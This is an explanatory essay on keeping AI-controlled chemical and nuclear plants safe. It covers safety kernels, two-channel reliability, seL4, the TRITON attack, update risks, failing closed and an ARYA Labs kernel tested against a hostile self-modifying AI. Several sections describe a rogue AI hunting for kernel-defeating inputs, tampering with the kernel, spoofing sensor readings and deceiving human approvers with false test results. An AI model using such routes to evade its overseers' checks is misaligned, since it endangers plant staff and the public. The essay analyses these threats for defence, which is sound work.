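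### Why two kernels are not twice the proof

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by installing two. If a plant had two kernels that each failed once in 10,000 demands, and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 100 million demands. But two copies of the same program are no better than one against a software fault, because they receive the same readings and produce the same wrong output. The kernels would at least have to be different programs.

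Even different programs written for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight, who later worked on the Virginia safety kernel, and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The reason may be that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each kernel fails on 1% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on 1 demand in 10,000 overall. On a hard demand, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so they fail together on 1 in a million of all demands. That is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, even though neither kernel affects the other.

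Testers would struggle to detect such a link. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. After a century of testing, testers would most likely have seen no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and so underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about a thousand.

### A kernel that may be perfect

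Assessors can avoid this problem if one of the two systems is simple enough. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a plant with two channels, either of which can shut it down. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults. They call B "perfect" if it would never fail critically, however long it ran. Assessors then estimate the chance that B is imperfect, rather than how often it fails.

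The argument has four steps:

1. The plant is safe if A works, and also if B is perfect. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B has a fault was settled when its designers finished it. It does not vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.

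The last step allows the two probabilities to be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 10 million demands. Across the 10,000 sites, that averages one failure every 10,000 years. About 46,000 tests can support the figure for A. The figure for B comes from the simplicity of its design and from proofs, inspection and testing, so neither figure requires billions of tests.

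If every site has the same channel B, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that B is perfect and no site ever has a failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is imperfect everywhere and failures could come every ten years. The average of one failure every 10,000 years expresses how much confidence assessors should have before they know which case they are in, not a rate that anyone would observe.

#### Faults that both channels share

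Both channels might rely on the same thermometer, or on the same engineer's mistaken idea of when the reaction becomes dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common-cause failures:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They think 1 in 10 million could be plausible for C, but suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. With the cautious value, the bound in the example rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 99,000, and the expected failure rate across the 10,000 sites is about one a century. Further work on B would then be almost useless, because even if B were certain to be perfect, the bound would improve by only 1%. The money would be better spent on a second type of sensor, or on an independent team to work out the limits again.

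#### Estimating the chance of imperfection

The value of p_B is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but say that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Their worked example uses 1 in 100.

It would help to have records of how often engineers have proved something about a program and later found it false. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that proof methods had improved but nobody was collecting this evidence. The claim is also fragile, since a single failure in the final tests shows that B is imperfect, and its makers then have to replace B. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

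#### Perfect enforcement of the wrong rule

A channel that works flawlessly can still act on a poor rule. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times. Its monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the software wrongly concluded that a data link had failed and reset it. The pilots' screens went blank while they were trying to recover.

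Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a rule and the danger it stands for shouldn't be judged as perfect or imperfect, because it is better in some situations than in others. A reactor's kernel might enforce a temperature limit perfectly while a hot spot develops far from the thermometer. Engineers have to estimate how often that happens and include it in the reliability calculation as an ordinary failure probability.

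#### Where the AI fits

In a plant under AI control, the kernel is the obvious candidate for channel B, since a learned system would be a poor choice. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think it unlikely that a perfect, or even possibly perfect, learned model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

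Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a monitor that watches a working controller, which is closer to how a kernel supervises an AI. If the AI issues dangerous commands at a rate F, the rate of undetected ones is at most

M + F × p_B

where M covers failures in anything the AI and the kernel share. With one dangerous command a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an imperfect kernel, one site could expect an undetected command every 1,000 years, apart from shared failures. A better AI lowers F, so its quality still matters even with a kernel in place.

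### Sizewell B

Britain's regulator faced these questions in the early 1990s, when it assessed Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. That assessment prompted the work on possibly perfect channels. The reactor has a primary protection system that runs on software and a secondary one that is hard-wired, and either can shut the reactor down.

The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and it checks its own hardware and manages its own spare parts. Littlewood and Rushby report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was completely correct, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The target for the two systems together was one failure in 10 million demands. ONR explains that the usual way to reach this target was to claim that the secondary system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, which relied on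 that system being simple hardware.

While the systems were being designed, ministers told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The combined figure therefore does not apply to the rarest faults, for which the reactor depends on software alone. That can still be acceptable because these faults are so rare. If one occurs once in 10,000 years and the software misses one in 1,000, the software would fail to stop such a fault once in 10 million years. Hansard's *Sizewell B* adds that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator use the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

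The inspectors' 2008 guide turned this experience into general limits. Unless an operator justifies a better figure, inspectors should assume that complex technology will respond correctly to only about nine demands in ten. To claim more, the operator must show that the software's makers followed excellent practice, and independent specialists must examine the finished product. If they find many errors, the operator must correct them and find out whether the same way of working left errors elsewhere. Even with all this evidence, ONR considered one failure in 10,000 demands the best justifiable claim for a computer-based system whose failure could cause a very large radioactive release. It allowed that better methods might one day support a stronger claim.

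The guide also warns inspectors about operators who add up small amounts of credit from several weak computer systems. It says the independence of two complex computer systems is an open question, so the second system should ideally be simple hardware. A company could not satisfy a regulator who follows this guide by having one AI check another.

For the 10,000 sites, this approach would mean software that fails once in 10,000 demands, backed up by separate hardware that shares nothing with it and fails once in 100,000. A hard-wired circuit can compare a temperature with a limit but would have trouble estimating how much unreacted material a vessel contains, so only a kernel's simpler rules can have this kind of backup. Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged that the target for a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, was one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than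 Sizewell B's, without matching progress in ways to show that a system meets it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers hope to avoid statistics by proving that an AI's actions are safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues describe how in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the actions meet the specification in that model.

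For the reactor, the world model would contain equations for the heat of the reaction, the cooling and the time the valves take to open and close. The specification might be that the temperature never exceeds 200°C. A proof would cover every permitted sequence of commands, including those that no tester would think of.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these methods. ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The plan also included software to check the proofs. If that checker is small and correct, it does not matter that an AI found the proof, just as Sha's computer can accept a sorted list from a program it does not trust.

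ARIA had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine-learning work, in a phase scheduled to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In late 2025 it moved away from that plan and expanded the work on mathematical tools instead. ARIA then announced in *Safeguarded AI* that applications would concentrate on cybersecurity, and it names microelectronics as another likely early field. It had previously sought applications in fields including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

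ARIA says that its core mission of building mathematical tools for assuring AI has not changed. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, from the programme's second version, describes the original aim as demonstrating that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA had said that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in one of those fields. The new priorities make an early demonstration at a hazardous plant less likely, but they are not evidence that the method would fail there. Software and chips are easier to model than a reactor because engineers have exact descriptions of how they are supposed to work.

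#### If the model is wrong

Littlewood and Strigini raised the main objection in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real ones may differ. They suggest a cautious way to account for this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever the description is wrong:

P(failure) ≤ P(model wrong) + P(failure if the model is right)

A proof can reduce the second term to almost zero. But if engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important, such as a side reaction that begins at 150°C, they cannot use the proof alone to claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000.

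The model does not have to be exact, however. Instead of assuming that the feed valve responds in 12 seconds, engineers can prove that the reactor is safe for any response time up to 25 seconds. By the earlier formula, the latest safe trip temperature then falls from 182°C to

200 − (0.5 × 25) − 12 = 175.5°C

Giving up 6.5 degrees of operating range protects the plant against an ageing valve. Margins like this work for temperatures and flows because a small error usually has a small effect. The kernel's own code can't be protected this way, since one wrong character can completely change its behaviour.

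A margin also cannot cover a reaction that is missing from the model. The kernel could guard against some omissions by comparing the model's predictions with the readings and shutting the plant down when they diverge. That helps if the difference appears while there is still time to act.

Proofs about the AI itself are much further away. Bensalem and colleagues say that traditional verification has trouble with programs of a few thousand lines, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. They conclude that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees for learned systems, and recommend aiming for statistical guarantees instead. For a plant, it is more realistic to prove properties of the kernel and the equipment, and to let the AI do anything the kernel permits.

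### When the AI chooses the demands

Every failure rate so far depends on demands arriving by chance. Littlewood and Rushby define failure in terms of a randomly selected demand, and the 46,000 tests are informative only if they resemble the demands that will occur in operation. A rogue AI can change both how often demands occur and which ones occur.

If the AI pushed each of the 10,000 plants to its limit once a day, there would be 3.65 million demands a year instead of 1,000. Kernels that fail once in 10,000 demands would fail 365 times a year instead of once a decade. Operators can prevent most of these failures by investigating every demand and taking control away from the AI after the first few.

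The operators would find it harder to stop an AI that needs only one demand. Suppose the kernel has a fault that appears for one combination of readings in a billion. Random demands would trigger it about once in a million years across all the sites, which meets the target exactly. An AI that knew the combination could create it deliberately, and the kernel would fail the first time. An AI that had a copy of the kernel and could try a million combinations a second would need about 17 minutes to try a billion. It would still have to produce the combination that triggers the fault in a real plant, which may be physically impossible, but the operators cannot tell from the failure rate whether it is.

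The bound for two channels also weakens. If channel A fails on any demand, a capable AI may find and choose that demand, so p_A no longer offers protection. In the earlier example, the bound rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the chance that B is imperfect. That figure still applies because a perfect channel has no weak point to find, however long the AI searches.

Assessors would have to estimate it differently, though. Passing 46,000 random tests is poor evidence that no bad combination exists. A proof that covers every input is much better, and so is a long, determined search for failures by people or other AI systems. If all the sites use the same kernel, the 1 in 1,000 is also the chance that a single weakness exposes all of them. A chemical company might accept that chance because the harm its plants could cause is limited, but it would be far too high for a laboratory that could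 make mirror bacteria.

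## Whether a safety kernel can be protected against hacking

If engineers have proved a safety kernel correct for every input, a rogue AI cannot find a combination of readings that makes the kernel allow something unsafe, as long as the plant still runs the program they proved correct. But the AI, or an outsider who has taken it over, might alter the kernel, send commands that bypass it or feed it false readings. Tamper resistance is a component's ability to keep enforcing its rules despite such attacks.

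### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force study that proposed the security kernel also set the standard for protecting one. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
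- Every request passes through it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

A safety kernel needs the same qualities, but it controls access to valves instead of files. Sending every request through the kernel serves the same purpose as Rushby's condition that nothing outside the kernel can break a safety rule.

Anderson points out that programs exempt from the checks become part of the security mechanism, so engineers have to protect and verify them too. For example, if a technician's laptop can open a drain valve without going through the kernel, the laptop is part of the trusted base. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including hardware, sensors and people with access.

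The computers of the day did not meet this standard. In one Honeywell system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this restriction whenever the operating system was acting for a user. The operating system therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify. A safety kernel could fail in the same way today. Its code might be only 500 lines long, but if it ran on an ordinary operating system with tens of millions of lines, an error in any of them might let the AI's software alter the kernel.

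### The argument that hackers can break any kernel

A short argument seems to settle the matter against safety kernels:

1. Hackers can break any software.
2. A safety kernel is software.
3. Therefore, hackers can break a safety kernel.

The claim about all software rests on long experience. Anderson reported that every known team hired to break into a computer system had succeeded. But nearly all of this experience concerns large programs that nobody had proved correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, an operating system with 30 million lines would contain 30,000 to 90,000 bugs, while a 500-line kernel would contain about one, which engineers have a realistic chance of removing.

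"Break" also has two meanings in the claim that hackers can break any software. It can mean exploiting an error in the code, in which case a single program without exploitable errors would refute the claim. It can also mean making the protection fail by any method, such as bribing a technician. Hackers probably can break any software in this second sense, but anyone with a spanner can also disable a relief valve. The argument then shows only that somebody with enough access can defeat a safety kernel, not that a controlling AI has that access.

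Nor does all of a safety kernel have to be software, since hard-wired circuits can enforce its simplest rules.

### seL4

The best evidence that code can resist attack is seL4, an operating system kernel developed by researchers in Australia. An operating system kernel controls what every other program on the computer can access. A safety kernel could run on top of seL4 as a separate program with sole access to the valves, while the AI's software ran in another compartment. seL4 would then keep the AI from altering or bypassing the safety kernel. seL4 is not itself a safety kernel and has no rules about temperatures or valves, so the safety kernel's rules would need their own proof.

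The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes proofs about seL4 in which a computer checked each step. The central proof, finished in July 2009, shows that seL4's code does what its specification says and nothing more. Another proof shows that the machine code matches the code the programmers wrote, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it. Anderson worried in 1972 that a compiler might insert a hidden way in, and wanted its output checked independently.

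Further security proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets. In a plant, protection against changes matters most, because it prevents the AI's software from rewriting the safety kernel.

According to the Foundation, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no error of this kind in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. By Heiser's rule of thumb, code of that length would have 10 to 30. The Foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone can inspect them. Heiser says that at a hacking conference in 2021, the US military's research agency invited visitors to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded. As Anderson warned, failed break-ins show little by themselves, so the proofs are the better reason for confidence.

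#### What the proofs assume

The proofs hold only if certain other things work. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- The hardware behaves as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors are correct, as are about 1,200 lines that start the system.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, are absent or behave properly.

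The confidentiality proof also does not cover leaks through the timing of events. Such leaks would matter less in a plant than in a bank, because the main aim there is to keep the AI from changing things.

A user can lose part of the guarantee without changing the code, because each proof applies only to certain combinations of processor and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists these combinations. For the 64-bit processors common in desktop computers, it lists the proof that the code matches its specification but not the security proofs. Heiser notes that the proofs also cover only one processor core, so an engineer who switched on a second core to make the system faster would be running an unverified version.

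#### Progress and flaws in 2026

Two important gaps closed during 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, proved the real-time version correct on one family of processors, RISC-V. This version can reserve processor time for urgent tasks, which a safety kernel needs because a correct trip is useless if it has to wait for the AI's calculations. Proofcraft also completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. Work on multicore processors continues.

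These assumptions can fail. In the same year, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) described a flaw in how seL4 handles a processor's fast temporary memory, which the proofs assume it does correctly. The flaw could crash the whole system, and it affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm processors, including verified ones. Only programs with unusual privileges could trigger it, and the standard tools for building fixed systems do not grant those privileges. The release also fixed a more serious flaw that could have let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in a configuration that nobody had verified.

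A later release fixed more problems in code that the proofs do not cover, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of them. The Foundation has acknowledged small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the system. These defects do not invalidate the proofs, but they show where an attacker would look. A company that relied on seL4 would have to check the unverified code separately and choose hardware that fits the proofs.

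Proving each part of a plant correct also does not prove that the whole plant is correct. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability."

### The TRITON attack

In 2017, hackers attacked a safety instrumented system at an oil refinery or petrochemical plant in the Middle East (US agencies use both descriptions). Such systems are supposed to work when everything else has failed. The malware, known as TRITON or Trisis, was built for safety controllers made by Schneider Electric.

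The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says that the hackers designed TRITON to stop the safety system from working while it appeared to operate normally. If they had succeeded, the plant could have run without its trips, and the staff would not have known. Instead, the malware twice caused a fault, and each time the safety system shut the plant down.

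The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, and imposed sanctions on it in October 2020. In March 2022, prosecutors unsealed charges against one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, who they say also took part in a failed attempt to hack a US company with similar refineries. No court has tested the charges. A week after they were unsealed, the Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* announced sanctions on Gladkikh and two of the institute's managers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector.

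TRITON is strong evidence that hackers can reach a safety system even when its only task is protection. A safety system's separate sensors and logic protect against a fault in the main controller, but not against a person who attacks both systems. The case is much weaker evidence about seL4, because the refinery's controllers had no comparable proof. The shutdowns are also little reassurance about future attacks, because they resulted from a mistake that a more careful attacker might not make.

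### Everything else the kernel depends on

Even a kernel with flawless code can fail if something else it relies on is faulty or compromised. In a plant, it would have at least six such dependencies.

| The kernel depends on | What can go wrong | How a plant can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The kernel applies the right rule to a false temperature | Use several kinds of sensor, wired directly to the kernel |
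| Maintenance access | Someone changes a limit or leaves the kernel switched off | Require two people on site, and restrict the AI until they finish |
| Updates | A harmful program replaces the verified one | Update rarely, after independent checks |
| Signing keys | A harmful change carries a valid signature | Divide approval among several people and keep the keys offline |
| Suppliers | The equipment arrives with a hidden flaw | Have another organisation check the finished product |
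| Staff | Someone approves a dangerous change | Get a second opinion through a channel the AI cannot influence |

Suppose each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

The kernel in the earlier examples had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault, which raises the total only from 5.9% to about 6.0%. The figures are invented, but a company in this position would gain far more from securing its maintenance laptops than from another proof about the code.

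#### False readings

A proof about the kernel refers to the readings it receives, not to the temperature in the vessel. The reactor in the earlier calculation is damaged at 200°C and trips at 182°C. If an attacker made its thermometer read 20 degrees low, the kernel would still trip the reactor at a reading of 182°C, as designed, but the vessel would already be at 202°C.

Three thermometers would help if the kernel used the middle reading, because one false value could not move the result far. They would help much less if all three sent their readings through the same computer, where one intruder could change them together. A cryptographic signature stops anyone from altering a reading on its way to the kernel and proves which sensor sent it, but it doesn't prove that the reading is correct. The kernel can also compare different physical quantities. If the vessel's temperature seems steady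 while the cooling water is carrying away much more heat than usual, at least one reading is probably wrong.

#### Suppliers and staff

Anderson recognized that a manufacturer's programmers could add a backdoor while maintaining a system, and recommended that only people with security clearance produce the critical parts. Buyers of a safety kernel face the same risk from its programmers, its chip makers and the company that installs it. They can have someone verify the finished machine code, as seL4's developers do. Checking a finished chip is much harder, and Heiser acknowledges that seL4, like any operating system, depends completely on its hardware.

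State hackers already target the people who run energy systems. In a separate case unsealed with the TRITON charges, the Department of Justice accuses three Russian intelligence officers of a campaign that sent deceptive messages to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and organisations. The campaign reached the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, but the affected computers had no direct connection to the plant's controls.

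A plant can require several people to approve a change. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of deceiving any one of them, the chance of deceiving two is 1 in 10,000, but only if the two judge independently. If the AI controlling the plant prepares the test results for both, it could mislead them with the same false document. The second person therefore needs a separate source of evidence, such as a test that the AI did not run.

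### The update dilemma

An attacker can subvert a kernel through the same route engineers use to update it. Making updates impossible removes that route, but the kernel then keeps every error it had when engineers installed it, and its safety rules may no longer suit the plant.

Critical software has needed updates to fix flaws, and attackers have allegedly used updates to spread malware. The seL4 flaw fixed in July 2026 had been present in all earlier versions on the affected processors, so a plant that could not update would have been stuck with it. Schneider Electric issued a patch for its safety controllers after TRITON, according to CISA's *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector*. But the Department of Justice also alleges that the three intelligence officers' group hid malware in genuine updates from makers of industrial control systems between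 2012 and 2014, which would have infected customers who installed those updates promptly. The group allegedly infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods.

The frequency of updates makes a large difference. Suppose each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing in a dangerous change, through an attack or a mistake. With monthly updates, the chance over 20 years is

1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰ ≈ 2.4%

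With one update every five years, it is about 0.04%. If the original kernel had a 0.1% chance of a dangerous fault, monthly updates would be much more dangerous than the faults they were meant to fix, but occasional updates could be worth the risk. A small kernel has the further advantage of needing fewer updates, since it has fewer errors to fix and fewer reasons to change.

Engineers can also make the limits easier to change than the program. Suppose an ageing valve means the reactor should trip at 175.5°C instead of 182°C. Operators could make that change at once, because a lower trip temperature is safer. Raising it again would require a review. The program would stay fixed for years, and nobody could use the settings to raise the limit above a built-in maximum.

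This works only where one direction is clearly safer. A minimum flow of cooling water may protect the reactor, but too much cold water can let unreacted chemicals build up. And someone who lowers every limit far enough can still shut the plant down.

If many plants use the same kernel, its update system is a possible common cause of failure. One stolen signing key might give an attacker access to 10,000 sites. Staged releases would not stop a patient attacker, who could include a change that stays inactive until every site has installed it. Having technicians replace the kernel's chip in person would remove the risk of a remote attack, but it would require 10,000 visits, and everyone would still have to trust the factory and the technicians.

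### Failing closed

A protective system fails closed if losing it stops the activity it protects against. When a kernel that fails closed crashes, loses power or gives an unreadable answer, the equipment treats this as a refusal. An attacker who disables such a kernel causes an outage but does not gain control of the valves. This happened with TRITON, when a fault in the safety system stopped the refinery.

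This protects only against failures the equipment can detect. A subverted kernel that keeps sending valid permission does not appear to have failed, and TRITON's designers apparently aimed for something close to this.

For software, refusing every action is usually enough, because an AI agent that cannot send an email does no harm by waiting. In a plant, blocking every command could leave the cooling too weak, so "failing closed" has to mean moving to a safe state. For the reactor, engineers could use valves that need power to keep the feed open and the emergency cooling shut. If the kernel lost power or withdrew its permission, springs would close the feed valve and open the cooling valve.

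An outage is dangerous in a plant that cannot quickly reach a safe state, such as a nuclear reactor that needs cooling for days after shutdown. Even when the plant itself is safe, an outage can endanger people who depend on it, such as patients in a hospital that loses its water supply when a waterworks stops pumping. In these cases, a backup controller with its own power supply should start if the kernel stops working. That controller becomes part of the trusted base and needs the same protection as the kernel.

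Failing closed also gives an attacker an easy way to stop production. Frequent outages, like frequent false alarms, could lead managers to bypass the kernel, giving the attacker the opening that the kernel had blocked. The harm from a crash like the one caused by the seL4 flaw depends on the plant. It would probably ruin a batch of product in a reactor with spring-loaded valves, but it might cause an accident in a plant that relied on the same computer to run its cooling pumps.

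### A kernel built to contain AI agents

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, which the US company ARYA Labs published in June 2026, is a recent attempt to apply these principles to AI. The company's kernel decides whether an AI agent may carry out actions on a computer system. It has four main properties:

- It runs separately from the agent, which can read its interface but cannot change its code, settings or records.
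- It checks each action beforehand and sits on the only route by which the agent can act.
- It fails closed. If the kernel does not answer, the action does not happen, and the agent will not start without a working kernel.
- It keeps signed records that outsiders can verify, using a key that the kernel itself does not hold.

The separation and the single route correspond to Anderson's first two requirements. The signed records also let outsiders detect a kernel that has started to approve everything, which the 1972 list did not provide for. But they do not prevent the kernel's first bad decision, which in a plant might be enough to cause an accident.

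ARYA Labs tested the kernel on a self-improving AI system that can modify its own components. The company built a hostile version of the AI and ran it in a copy of the real system, where it attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, the kernel refused a further 300 attempts, including harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 requests, which included forged approvals, no request bypassed the kernel.

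By the formula used earlier for tests without a failure, 704 successes would support 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.65%. That figure applies only to attacks like those in the tests, which came from categories ARYA Labs had already thought of. The company calls the result evidence of robustness against the tested attacks, not a proof of completeness. Its own staff ran the tests, and it had not yet hired outsiders to attack the kernel.

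The company also proved a small part of the program correct, the function that decides whether a request may go ahead based on the state of the connection to the kernel. This function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs, and the proof covers all of them. The code that checks signatures, keeps the log and evaluates the rules has been tested but not proved correct. seL4's proofs cover far more of its code.

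The kernel's development gives one reason to be cautious about tests. When ARYA Labs rewrote the kernel in a different programming language, the new version matched the old one on all 1,000 prepared requests. But the first full daily comparison after the new version went into service showed nine differences that a smaller sample had missed.

ARYA Labs leaves several threats outside its guarantee:

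- Someone manipulates the AI before it makes a request.
- The AI does harm through what it writes.
- An attacker learns something from the pattern of approvals and refusals.
- An attacker overloads the kernel, which causes an outage.
- An insider misuses the operator's signing key.

The company also assumes that the computers and networks around the kernel are secure, and in the tests the hostile AI could not read the operator's key. These limits are reasonable for a software product, but together they leave out much of what a plant must trust to stay safe, and they exclude risks such as harmful advice to staff and misuse of keys. The tests also involved no sensors, valves or chemicals, so they did not show whether a plant could reach a safe state after the kernel refused a command.

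### AI as attacker and defender

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects, and by 22 May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%.

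The model can also turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete attack by morning. Access to a capable model might now replace the years of training an attacker used to need.

Defenders can use the same models, but fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one. By late May, the projects' maintainers had been told of 1,596 flaws and had fixed 97, or about 6%. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more but lack the capacity to report them yet. Maintainers will have fixed more flaws since May, but a chemical plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix.

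Industrial equipment may have some protection for now. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier argues that models do best on software like that in their training data, such as web browsers and Linux, and are probably weakest on industrial control systems and older specialised devices. He adds that an attacker who knows such a field well could make up for the model's weakness. A controlling AI might acquire some of that knowledge by working with the plant's equipment every day, so obscurity is a poor reason to trust a kernel.

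#### Why size decides who gains

Suppose a defender's AI finds and fixes 99% of the flaws in a program, and programs start with two flaws per 1,000 lines. An operating system with 30 million lines would go from 60,000 flaws to 600, but an attacker may need only one. A 500-line kernel would go from one expected flaw to 0.01, so 99 kernels out of 100 would have none left. AI tools that find flaws therefore favour defenders in a small kernel, but favour attackers in the large software around a plant, at least until repairs catch up.

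A proof can remove the remaining doubt about the code, and a small kernel also makes the proof more practical. According to Heiser, the original proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, and the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a 500-line kernel had a proportionally smaller specification, its proof would take about two person-weeks, or about eight person-months if the effort grew only in proportion to size. Either is a modest effort for a component that thousands of plants might share, although a kernel that has to predict a chemical reaction would need a more difficult proof, which would take longer.

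AI could further reduce the effort of writing proofs, since most of the work on seL4 was manual and a proof checker can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. People would still have to read the specification to make sure it contains the right rules, which is another reason to keep it short.

AI's skill at finding flaws is so far much better documented than its ability to produce verified software for plants. Heiser expects that automated tools will be able to verify many of the small programs that run on seL4, most of which are under 500 lines. A full verification of one operating system built from such programs is due in 2027. If that succeeds, defenders could extend proofs beyond the kernel to the software that connects it to sensors and valves, though the proofs would still not cover the thermometers, the chip factory or the technicians.

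Engineers can also make the kernel harder to attack by limiting the inputs it accepts from the AI. Suppose it accepts only four numbers, each a valve position from 0 to 100% in whole percentage points. The AI could then send 101⁴, or about 104 million, possible commands. At a million a second, testers could try them all against a given set of readings in less than two minutes. A kernel that accepted written instructions or whole programs would have far too many possible inputs to test, and much more code where a flaw could go unnoticed.

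## Physical safeguards and limits on the AI's authority

A safety kernel is usually a program, so someone with enough access could change it, however well engineers protect it. Other safeguards contain no program. A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes a spring, and no command from an AI can hold it shut. These safeguards are cruder than a kernel and offer no protection against some accidents. Companies can also limit the danger by giving the AI less authority, but they have commercial reasons to keep extending it.

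### Safeguards that contain no program

Inherently safer design means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who developed the idea in the 1970s, summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak." The gas that escaped at Bhopal was an intermediate, a chemical the plant made only to turn into something else, and the plant stored tonnes of it for convenience. A plant that used the gas as fast as it made it would have needed to hold only kilograms.

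The same idea works for the reactor that runs at 80°C, if one of its two liquids flows gradually into the other. Suppose that a full batch of this feed would warm the contents by 150°C if it all reacted without cooling, and that the vessel fails at 140°C. The reaction can then heat the vessel to at most about

T_max = T + X × 150

where T is the temperature when the cooling stops and X is the share of the feed that is in the vessel but has not yet reacted. If the AI adds all the feed at once, X is 1 and the vessel heads for 230°C. If the feed comes from a tank that holds only a third of a batch, X cannot exceed one third, and the temperature peaks at 130°C.

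The AI could still do damage by warming the vessel to 100°C first, because the peak would then be 150°C. The plant can prevent this with a heating supply that never gets hotter than 85°C, which limits the peak to 135°C. The AI must also be unable to refill the tank while the vessel is hot. A technician could refill it by hand after reading a thermometer on the vessel, but each batch would then need three fills instead of one.

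Physical parts can also limit how fast conditions change. A steel plate with a small hole, bolted into the feed pipe, restricts the flow, and a stop on the cooling valve keeps it from closing completely. The hotter reactor described earlier had a trip at 182°C that worked only if the temperature rose no faster than 0.5°C per second. A plate and a stop could enforce that limit without a kernel. The pump needs a limit too, because flow through a hole grows with the square root of the pressure difference across it, so an AI that quadrupled this difference would double the flow.

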